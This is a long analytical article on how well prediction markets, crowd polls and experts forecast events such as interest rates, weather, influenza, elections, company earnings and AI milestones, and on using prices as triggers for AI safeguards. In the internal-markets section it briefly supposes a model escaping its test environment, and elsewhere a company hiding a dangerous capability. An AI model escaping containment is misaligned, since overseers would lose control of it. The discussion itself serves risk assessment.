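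The researchers first converted the prices of contracts with different thresholds into a set of probabilities. In July 2025, for example, a contract that paid $1 if the Fed's interest rate was above 4% in December cost 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The 18-cent difference implies an 18% chance that the rate would land between the two. From the full set of probabilities, they calculated a mean, a median and a most likely value, and compared each with the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises a survey of economists taken shortly before each release.

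Kalshi's median forecast had a typical error of 0.063 percentage points for headline inflation, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, Kalshi's mean forecast and the consensus both had an error of 0.070. For unemployment, the error was 0.107 for Kalshi and 0.109 for the consensus.

Diercks and colleagues describe the result on headline inflation as a statistically significant improvement, but it is fragile. They made 18 comparisons, covering three statistics, three ways of reading the prices and two measures of error. Three of the 18 met the loosest conventional threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce one or two. Kalshi was never significantly worse, but its traders can read economists' published forecasts before they trade, so a market that added no information of its own should roughly match those forecasts.

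Since 2022, the interest-rate outcome that Kalshi traders thought most likely on the day before each Fed meeting had been right every time. Futures contracts, the traditional market measure, had a small average error. The difference came from one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's prices favoured the half-point cut that followed. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi was as accurate as the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

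A market's clearer advantage here is that its forecast is always up to date. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. In the summer of 2025 the Kalshi price of a July rate cut rose to 25 cents after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong employment report. A trigger tied to the survey could not have reflected either change until the next round.

Superforecasters had a better Brier score than Polymarket in a study of central bank decisions in the US, the UK, the EU and Japan over two years, which Aaron Brown discusses in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Betting $1 on the superforecasters' side of each of their 6,393 disagreements with the market would have made $477, a return of about 7.5%. Brown calculated that the best mixture gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight and Polymarket 40%, and that it beat both. He chose the weights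 after seeing the outcomes, so the same mixture would probably do less well on new questions. But his result, like that of Dana and colleagues, indicates that prices and stated probabilities each contain information that the other lacks.

### Weather and influenza

Tomorrow's temperature is a harder test for a market because the competing forecasts are so good. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied Kalshi contracts for seven American cities over 7,590 city-days. Each contract covers a narrow band of temperatures, and he averaged the midpoints of the bands, weighted by price, to get the market's forecast. If the bands centred on 80.5°F, 82.5°F and 84.5°F cost 20, 50 and 30 cents, the forecast is 82.7°F.

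An hour after trading opened, on the day before the one being forecast, the market's typical (root-mean-square) error was 2.44°F. The best single public forecast was the National Blend of Models, a statistical combination from the US National Weather Service, with an error of 2.70°F. The service's official forecast, which human forecasters edit, had an error of 2.83°F. The market's error was therefore about 10% lower than that of the best single forecast and 14% lower than that of the official one.

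Most of that lead disappears against a fairer benchmark, a weighted average of all six public forecasts. Crosier set the weights for each city every day, using only past results. The market beat this combination by 3% at the opening hour and by 4% in the evening. By the next morning it was still 3% ahead, but the difference was only weakly significant. So anyone could have got much of the traders' apparent insight by averaging free forecasts.

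The remaining 3% or 4% is impressive, because hardly any question has better public forecasts than the weather. Crosier also found that when the market and the National Blend disagreed, the Blend later moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards the Blend. The market's lead was largest where the weather was hardest to predict, such as in Chicago and Philadelphia, which get cold fronts. It had no consistent lead in Miami, where the weather changes little from day to day.

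A study of influenza found the opposite. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) examined 16 Polymarket markets on the cumulative rate of flu hospitalisations in the US between January and May 2026. It compared their prices with the forecasts that research groups submit to FluSight, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project, and with the FluSight ensemble, which combines those forecasts. The market ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual models and did worse than the ensemble on every measure.

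A poor forecaster can still be useful if she notices things that others miss. To check for this, Dudley and Magdaleno mixed the two sources as

*α* × ensemble + (1 − *α*) × market

and looked for the value of *α* that gave the best score. On the Brier score and on a logarithmic score the best value was 1, so the market got no weight. On a third measure the market got 18%, but the improvement was tiny. They searched for the weight with the outcomes already in hand, which should have made it easier for the market to earn a place.

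The test has weaknesses. It covers one exchange and part of one flu season, and the market's score is averaged over the whole time it was open. Late prices could reflect data that the FluSight groups did not have, which helped the market, but its earliest prices may predate the groups' forecasts.

The measles comparison strengthens this result. Measles has no expert ensemble, so Dudley and Magdaleno compared the market with a standard statistical model that only extrapolates past case counts. The model beat the market in every month from January to April 2026, and its logarithmic score was about 34% better on average. Traders could have run the same model and adjusted its forecasts for what they had read in the news.

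Errors in the prices may help explain what went wrong. A cumulative hospitalisation rate can't go down, yet in the first flu market traders left nearly 8% of the probability on values below the one already reported. That share shrank over the season but never reached zero. Trading averaged between $15,000 and $25,000 a week, so skilled traders had little reason to spend time correcting the prices.

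Weather and flu both have excellent public models, so having a good model doesn't determine whether a market will beat it. That seems to depend on whether enough traders use the model and then improve on it. The oldest of Crosier's weather markets had run daily since 2021, and their traders learned every day how wrong they had been. The flu markets were a few months old and settled once a week.

### Elections

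The best-known evidence for prediction markets is the 2024 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won. Most forecasters who used opinion polls saw a very close race, while Polymarket favored Trump by 58% to 42% (Undark, *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling*, 2026).

One election says very little about which forecast was better. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* gives a worked case. Its author had been 90% confident that the forecasting site Metaculus was right to say 50% and that Polymarket was wrong to say 60%. If Metaculus was right, Trump's win had a probability of 0.5, and if Polymarket was right, 0.6. The author's confidence in Metaculus should therefore fall to

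(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88

or from 90% to 88%. Distinguishing a 50% forecaster from a 60% one takes many elections.

Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* avoided this problem by covering more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, had predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

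These figures make Polymarket look worse than it was. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many novelty contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and those were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Counting correct predictions is also crude, because perfectly calibrated markets with favourites at 60% would be wrong 40% of the time. Clinton and Huang compared exchanges only with one another, so their figures don't show whether markets beat professional forecasters.

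Two of their other findings matter more for anyone who plans to rely on a price. After allowing for the type of contract, they found that markets with more trading were not more accurate, so high volume does not guarantee accuracy. They also found that prices were inconsistent. A contract on Kamala Harris and one on Trump should together cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. Identical contracts also had different prices on different exchanges, so a price might cross a developer's 40% threshold on one exchange but not on another.

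Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the same presidential race to see where new information reached prices first. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of this price discovery. An exchange can evidently lead on its main contract and still perform poorly on average across thousands of minor ones.

Direct comparisons with professional election forecasts have had mixed results. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that FiveThirtyEight's statistical model scored better than Polymarket, PredictIt and two other market-based sources in the 2022 midterms. For the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the markets did no better than forecasts based on opinion polls and similar data for most of the campaign,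 but did better near election day, when the polls had become stale. This fits the Good Judgment Project's experience that markets do best in the last few weeks.

Individual races in 2026 can be cited for or against prediction markets. WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) reports that Kalshi gave the Democrat Sherrod Brown a 70% chance in Ohio's Senate race two days before he won it, while the forecaster Decision Desk HQ had not gone above 57% since early September. Decision Desk HQ uses market prices as one of its inputs, so the two forecasts weren't independent. In South Carolina, Kalshi and Polymarket still gave the Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance on the afternoon of election day, and she lost. The Reuters report *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the accuracy of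 Polymarket's election forecasts at about 98%. Nobody can judge that number without knowing how the source measured accuracy and how many of the races were safe seats.

### Which conditions favour which source

Most entries below rest on one or two studies, and the studies differ in more than one way at once. The entries are therefore more useful for choosing which source to try first than for ruling one out.

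| Condition | Favours a prediction market | Favours a prediction poll | Favours experts or their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question horizon | Days or weeks. Markets had drawn level with team polls by the last few weeks, and they passed election forecasts late in the 2026 midterms. | Months. Team polls had their largest lead at the start of long questions. | No clear advantage. Kalshi and the New York Fed's survey were equally accurate 150 days ahead. |
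| Number of traders | Many informed ones. An automated market maker helps when there are few. Clinton and Huang found that a high volume of bets alone did not improve accuracy. | Few people available, but with good records. In polls, 139 elite forecasters beat 430 ordinary ones. | Few informed traders and an existing expert forecast, as with influenza. |
| A good statistical model exists | Traders use the model and add to it, as with daily temperatures. | No good model exists, as with many geopolitical questions. | Experts combine several models and traders neglect them, as with influenza. Even a simple model beat the measles market. |
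| Speed of feedback | Daily, on the same kind of question, as with temperatures. | Slower, provided that enough questions resolve to show who is accurate. | Little or none. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had no record to go by, but their average was still much better than a typical individual. |

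## Markets, crowds and experts compared where some people know more

When the facts are public, adding forecasters helps because their separate mistakes cancel out, but this doesn't happen when everyone lacks the same fact. If an AI company has quietly built a model that can break into well-protected networks, a thousand outsiders who don't know about it will all underestimate the danger, and their agreement will make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

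A market can correct this if some of the people who know are willing and able to trade. When they buy, the price rises and outsiders learn from it. If their employers forbid trading or they don't want to bet, the price stays at the outsiders' average estimate, which can put a high probability on the wrong outcome.

Even when insiders do trade, the price may reveal only part of what they know. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose 100 outsiders with $1,000 each put the chance of a milestone at 20%, and one employee with $10,000 is certain it will happen. She stakes everything, and the price moves from 20 cents to 27. Employees who shared her certainty would need about $33,000 in total to push it to 40 cents. The price would move further if the outsiders noticed the buying and raised their own estimates, but outsiders who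 suspect they are dealing with an insider may stop trading.

### Why outsiders may refuse to trade

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a version of this "no-trade" result in 1982. An example shows the reasoning.

An outsider believes a milestone has a 40% chance and sees a contract on offer for 30 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Then she wonders why anyone would sell at that price. Suppose a third of the possible sellers are insiders, who know the outcome and sell only if the milestone will be missed, while the other two-thirds sell regardless. An offer is then more likely when the milestone will be missed, so the offer itself is bad news. Her estimate should fall to

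(0.4 × 2/3) / (0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.31

and her expected gain shrinks to less than a cent. If half the possible sellers are insiders, her estimate falls to 25% and she would lose 5 cents on average.

So she offers less. At the lower price some ordinary sellers drop out, which leaves a larger share of insiders, and she has to lower her offer again. If everyone reasons like this and wants only to profit from the others, trading stops.

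Real markets survive because people also trade for fun, to insure against a loss, or because they overrate their own judgement. A sponsor can also pay for an automated market maker that accepts losses. But trading can continue without correcting the price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that a distortion can persist if few informed traders trade against it. Contracts on whether an AI company will meet its own deadline may have a similar problem, since the people best placed to correct the price work for the company.

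### Did amateurs beat US intelligence analysts?

The best-known evidence that inside information matters little comes from the IARPA tournament. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Books, articles and forecasting companies have repeated the figure since.

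The data usually cited for it come from an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his co-authors. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market for intelligence staff, on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The internal market had a Brier score of about 0.23 and the Project's best method about 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%. Ignatius cannot have seen most of these results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared, and they don't know what data he was shown.

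Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin explain in their article for IFP that the comparison was also unfair. The Project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and applied its other statistical adjustments, while the analysts' market gave more weight to whoever was confident enough to bet heavily. Adjustments like the Project's can account for a large difference by themselves, as they did in Dana and colleagues' experiment. Leech and Yagudin report that a fair comparison reduced the amateurs' advantage to 10%, which was not statistically significant.

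*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), their earlier review for the consultancy Arb, reports that the Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while the plain average of the Project's forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein and his colleagues had picked the winning method after seeing the results, which makes it look better than it should, though they replied that several of the Project's other methods came within 2% of it.

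The study also didn't test superforecasters separately. The winning method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, but a 2017 article by the Project's researchers credited superforecasters alone with the 30%. The Project opened a superforecaster market in the year after the study period, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the method that had beaten the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler describe this result as the closest anyone can come to comparing superforecasters with the analysts.

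A rough tie is still surprising, because one side could read secret material and the other mostly read the news. Commenters on Arb's review suggested several explanations. Analysts specialise, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Only people with security clearance could trade, so the market was probably thin. People also tend to trust information more because it is secret, even when it is no better than what newspapers print. Nobody has separated these effects, so the study shows only that access to secret information gave no obvious advantage in that market, not that the information is worthless.

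A second study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared the analysts' market with the intelligence community's written reports. Such reports mostly express likelihood in phrases like "it is likely that", so five analysts who had not worked on the reports read them and turned the wording into probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate than those probabilities.

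Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed the conclusion. The five readers had first stated their own forecasts on the same questions, and the accuracy of those forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they inferred from the reports. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. A developer that wanted to act when its experts put a risk at 40% would have to ask them for probabilities, because it could not reliably infer those from their prose.

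### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a better example of what insiders can know. IFP reports that from early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk of an invasion as "notable", and later as "very high". Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction poll open to the public, didn't put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

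The Metaculus forecasters knew the analysts' conclusion, because the US government had been announcing it for weeks, but they had not seen the evidence behind it. They had to decide how far to trust a government that would not show its sources. Outsiders are in much the same position when AI companies warn about their own unreleased models. A crowd may discount such a warning as marketing, and will sometimes be right to do so.

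One case can't show which of the two sources is better, and outsiders sometimes see an event coming before experts do. An anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 while many public health experts were playing down the risk. Early signs of the pandemic were public, whereas much of the evidence about Russia's plans was secret. Share prices may also have shifted before opinion did in 2022, since Russian shares crashed a week before Russia invaded Ukraine. One advantage of a stock market over a poll is that people can profit from what they know without explaining how they know it.

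### Company earnings

A listed company's finance staff know its quarterly profit before the public does, so earnings contracts are a useful test of markets in which some people know more than others. Polymarket launched them in September 2025. Each contract pays $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the average forecast of professional analysts. That forecast is fixed on the day the contract opens, usually about a week before the announcement.

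*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers the first two months, with 299 contracts and an average trading volume of about $23,000. A price above 50 cents counted as a prediction of a "beat". In the newspaper article *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram says that the market was right 78% of the time on the day before the announcement, against 62% for the analysts. The March 2026 version of the paper gives the market's figure as 77%.

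Both numbers are less impressive given that about 74% of the companies beat the analysts' forecast. Someone with no skill could have been right that often by always predicting a beat.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Market, seven days before | 68% |
| Market, five days before | 74% |
| Market, three days before | 76% |
| Market, one day before | 77% |
| Analysts' late revisions | 62% |
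| Always predicting a beat | about 74% |

A week ahead, the market did worse than the simple rule, and on the last day it did only slightly better. The analysts seem to have done worse still, but they weren't asked directly whether the company would beat its target. Gómez-Cram and colleagues inferred the analysts' predictions from whether their average forecast rose or fell after the contract opened. For example, the researchers counted a rise from $1.25 to $1.26 a share as predicting a beat. They could do this for only 171 contracts, compared with 294 for the market's final prices.

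Analysts also have a reason to aim low, because companies like to announce that they have beaten expectations and analysts like to stay on good terms with companies. The share of companies that beat the forecast rose from about 45% in 1983 to about 75% in 2025. Polymarket's traders evidently knew this, since their average price on the last day was 71 cents. Much of the market's lead over the analysts therefore comes from correcting for a publicly known bias.

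JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street* reports a check by the brokerage Wolfe Research, which found that the prices did contain information beyond the usual rates. When Polymarket bettors expected a company to miss, it missed 44% of the time, compared with a historical rate of 18%. When they were very confident of a beat, it happened 90% of the time, compared with 81%. So the bettors could pick out companies that were more likely to miss, although more than half of the companies they expected to miss did not.

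Gómez-Cram and colleagues found the same in share prices. On the day of an announcement, the surprise relative to analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation in share returns. Adding the surprise relative to the market price raised this to 5.8%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but the market price evidently contained information that was missing from the analysts' average.

The market also reacted faster than analysts. At about nine in the morning on 2 October 2025, Tesla announced that it had delivered more cars than analysts expected. The price of its earnings contract rose from 44 cents at 9:02 to 68 cents at 9:14 and 80 cents at 9:53, and analysts raised their forecasts only afterwards. Tesla then missed its earnings target. The traders had reacted quickly to public news but overestimated how much it meant for profits. Across the whole sample, Gómez-Cram and colleagues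 found some evidence that prices overreacted in the last three days before an earnings announcement. A developer whose threshold was 70 cents would have acted within an hour of Tesla's press release, even though the predicted event did not happen.

### A few traders do most of the work

Any extra information in market prices need not come from the crowd as a whole. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors examined this in a second paper, using all Polymarket trades from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the data covered 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion in trades, or roughly $139,000 per event.

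Because some traders will have a good record by luck, the researchers compared the directions in which people traded with what random trading would have produced. LeCompte summarises the result in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reporting that 3.1% of accounts belonged to skilled traders and another 0.1% to market makers, and that the two groups together took over 30% of profits. The skilled traders' purchases predicted both later prices and final outcomes. Everyone else generated most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and Gomez-Cram says that their losses fund the informed minority. These markets avoid the no-trade problem because enough people are willing to trade at a loss.

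Skill was only partly stable. When the researchers checked later trades, 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled, far above 3.1%. Traders can also qualify without inside information, by reading news faster or calculating better, and trading records alone can't distinguish them from insiders.

Evidence from elections also suggests that a market's most active traders matter more than the crowd as a whole. In 2024, 86% of the traders in Kalshi's election markets were male and half were under 30. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that this imbalance did not bias prices towards the traders' political preferences. Where traders lived was related to which candidate they backed, but the relationship weakened among more active traders and disappeared among those with more than 100 trades, who did most of the trading and were mainly responsible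 for moving prices.

Siemroth offers a theory of why a few people could be enough. Research takes effort, and someone who can bet $100,000 gains more from it than someone who can bet $100. Wealthier traders therefore tend to be better informed, and they also move the price more, so no insider is necessary. But the theory depends on the contract being large enough to make the research worthwhile, and a small contract on an obscure AI benchmark may not be.

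Skilled traders can also take time to arrive. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examined prices on Intrade, a now-closed exchange, around the release of US election polls. Trading rose immediately after a poll came out, but many of the first traders were inexperienced and prices became less efficient. Prices improved only when experienced traders joined over the following hours.

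The number of accounts trading an AI contract is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its price. A developer would want to know whether traders with good records on similar questions have money in it. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can check this, but they can't see who owns the accounts.

### When the informed trader works for an AI company

Employees of AI companies know things they could profit from on prediction markets, including release dates, benchmark scores and safety test results, and some appear to have done so. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, which its policies forbid. Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a company that tracks trading data. It found that in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 new Polymarket accounts with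 no trading history bet a total of about $300,000 on the correct outcome. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove that any particular account used inside information.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, has a 2011 anti-fraud rule that forbids trading on confidential information obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty. The rule doesn't forbid trading while knowing more than the other side, because commodity markets exist partly so that farmers and oil companies can trade on what they know about their own business. An OpenAI engineer who bets on an unannounced release would normally breach a duty to her employer. OpenAI itself might not breach one by trading on its own plans, but an exchange can set stricter rules, and Kalshi's rulebook bans insider trading.

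People who care only about accurate prices have a reason to regret these bans. If the engineer may not trade, the price won't reflect what she knows. Her winning trades would move it in the right direction. If the contract were about a dangerous ability and her employer were hiding test results, her trade might be the only warning the public got.

Other traders lose money when insiders provide that warning. The people on the losing side of the browser contract could not have known that the question was already settled. If this happens often, the no-trade argument applies, and outsiders offer worse prices or leave. The market then loses the money that attracted informed traders. A market can probably function with some insider trading, but nobody has measured how much an AI contract could withstand.

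The employer also loses control of its secrets. If the price of a contract on a company's next model suddenly jumped, competitors would infer that the model was nearly ready. Criminals or foreign governments could infer that the company had something worth stealing, before the company had finished protecting it. Some employees can also influence the events they bet on. An engineer who has bet that a model will miss its deadline gains by working slowly, and a safety tester who has bet on a release date gains by passing the model.

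Timing further weakens the case for tolerating insider trading, which is likely to make the last price before an event very accurate but to improve the price a year ahead much less. An employee has little reason to tie up her savings for a year when she can wait until the launch date is firm, and the suspicious browser bets came less than two days before the launch. If protecting a model's weights takes twelve months, a price that jumps two days before the event is nearly useless as a trigger.

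A developer that wants its safeguards to reflect what its staff know has simpler options than letting them bet in public. It can publish its test results, which gives everyone the information at once without anyone losing money. If it can't publish them, it can ask its staff for forecasts privately.

### Markets inside an organisation

Several companies have run internal prediction markets. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, examined those at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm. Ford's employees, for example, forecast weekly car sales. The markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%.

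Google's market overpriced outcomes that would be good for Google, though this bias shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. The same bias would be a serious fault in an AI laboratory's market, and its effect would depend on the question. Optimistic staff might overprice a contract on whether the next model will reach an ambitious benchmark score, which would fire the trigger too early, or underprice one on whether the model will escape its test environment, which would fire the trigger too late.

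An internal market avoids some of the problems of a public one. Everyone in it works for the same company, so a trade doesn't have to reveal secrets to competitors. If the company gives employees the money to trade with, as Abaluck suggests, nobody loses their savings to a better-informed colleague. Employees who would never open a Polymarket account might also take part.

The number of traders would be small, but the company could run an automated market maker cheaply. With Hanson's formula and the setting of 250 mentioned earlier, the most it could lose on a yes-or-no contract that opens at 50 cents is

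250 × ln 2 ≈ $173

so a hundred such contracts would cost it at most about $17,000. The employees' time would cost far more.

Office politics are harder to fix. A researcher may not want to be seen betting that her manager's project will fail or that the company will have a security breach. Anonymous trading would help if employees trusted that it was anonymous. Staff could still influence some outcomes, and if a high price would delay the launch on which their bonuses depend, they have a reason to keep it low. In a company where only a few hundred people know the relevant facts, they might be able to do this without coordinating.

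The experience of US intelligence agencies suggests that an organisation may build a crowd forecasting system and then ignore it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies struggled to work crowd forecasts into their analysis, despite sponsoring research on them for a decade. A manager used to written assessments may have no obvious use for a price. A forecast trigger would at least solve that problem, because the organisation would decide in advance how to use the number.

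A company could also run an internal prediction poll, which works better than a market when few people take part. It might benefit from training its experts in forecasting first. IFP describes a project in which the forecasting company Hypermind gave 217 questions on infectious disease to experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. The experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and the people who were both did best. An AI laboratory could therefore teach forecasting to the engineers who already know its test results, which is easier than giving outsiders access to those results.

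Outsiders can't verify any of this unless the company gives them access. The company could publish a price and keep the trades secret, but the public would then have to trust that the traders were free to be honest. That matters a lot for a public commitment, but hardly at all when a company is planning its own safeguards.

### AI forecasters with inside access

Abaluck's proposal rests on the idea that an AI forecaster could read the company's records directly and would have no savings to invest or bonus to protect. How well it would work depends on how well AI systems forecast and how much the inside information would add.

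AI forecasters have become very good at public questions. By July 2026 they scored close to superforecasters on ForecastBench, though Good Judgment objected that the human scores were two years old. Metaculus avoids that objection by comparing bots with people who are forecasting at the same time. In each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, it set a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. The professionals won all four contests, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

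The gap has since narrowed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares forecasters on Metaculus' scale, where the older OpenAI model GPT-4o scores zero. The Metaculus crowd scores about 25, the best AI models with added forecasting software about 30, and professional forecasters about 35, though some of these figures are rough estimates. Without the added software, the best models score about 20.

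Contest results are noisier, because luck plays a large part when there are only about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people and bots answered about that many, on subjects such as elections and wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Midway through the summer Cup, Preseen's bot was in 40th place. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and in September the Hindustan Times reported the first win by an AI.

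The founder of one AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the system forecasts better than the best humans, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for carelessly set prices, more than a person has time for. The founder also said he couldn't repeat this because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

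These results all concern questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones. AI forecasters have less of a record on strange or distant events. Two systems estimated the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Astral Codex Ten's author, who supports such a treaty, thought the question too unusual for the systems to be reliable, and admitted that this was convenient for him to believe. The two systems' agreement is weak evidence, since they may have learned from much the same text and found the same articles.

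Better reasoning about public facts may do little to improve market forecasts. Astral Codex Ten estimates that if a market dominated by strong human forecasters gives 50% to something that is going to happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. The estimate relies on loose analogies with sports betting and chess, but it suggests that a better forecaster would seldom move a price past a threshold far from its current level.

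New information could do much more. An AI that found in a company's records that a model had already passed the relevant test could raise its forecast from 50% to nearly 100%. Existing systems depend heavily on what they can read. In a live test of AIA Forecaster, a forecasting system, removing its search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (higher is worse). That test compared forecasts with and without access to news, so it doesn't measure how much a company's private files would add beyond the news.

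A company could measure at little cost how much its internal records improve forecasts. It would run the same model twice on every question, once with only public sources and once with its internal records as well, and compare the Brier scores. If the forecasts were equally accurate, outsiders could use the public version and the company could keep its files closed. If the version with internal access did much better, a public market price would leave out much of what the company already knew.

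## How well markets, crowds and experts have forecast AI milestones

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated its progress even more than specialists did, despite their good record on geopolitics. Real-money markets have less of a record to judge, because traders have bet mainly on which company will lead or when companies will release models, and very little on what those models will be able to do.

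### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They finished forecasting on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

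By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
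| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events that all happened, the superforecasters have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. These figures are harsher than they should be, because the four results aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

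Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts also predicted faster progress on AI than the superforecasters did, and there it made them more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about technology in general as well as knowledge of AI.

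The superforecasters' mistake is probably related to how they earned the title. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earned it in the IARPA tournament and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The evidence that their skill lasts comes from geopolitical questions, where predicting little change usually works well. In the 2022 tournament, too, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a great deal, but even the median did not beat the trend. A developer that consults forecasters about AI should therefore also draw the trend line, which takes little effort, and ask them to explain any large departure from it.

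The institute also found that correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so these results give little help in deciding whose forecast of a disaster to believe.

### The standing expert panel

The institute's standing panel has been too cautious in its benchmark forecasts, even though it began in June 2025, long after language models had become famous. Its members don't seem to answer carelessly, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

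In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

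The benchmark's problems change, so later models could score lower on newer sets, but the institute will still count the 33%. A reader's comment under the article notes that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 beat it by three. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one model's score, but it is a more likely explanation for a record, which is the best result from many models.

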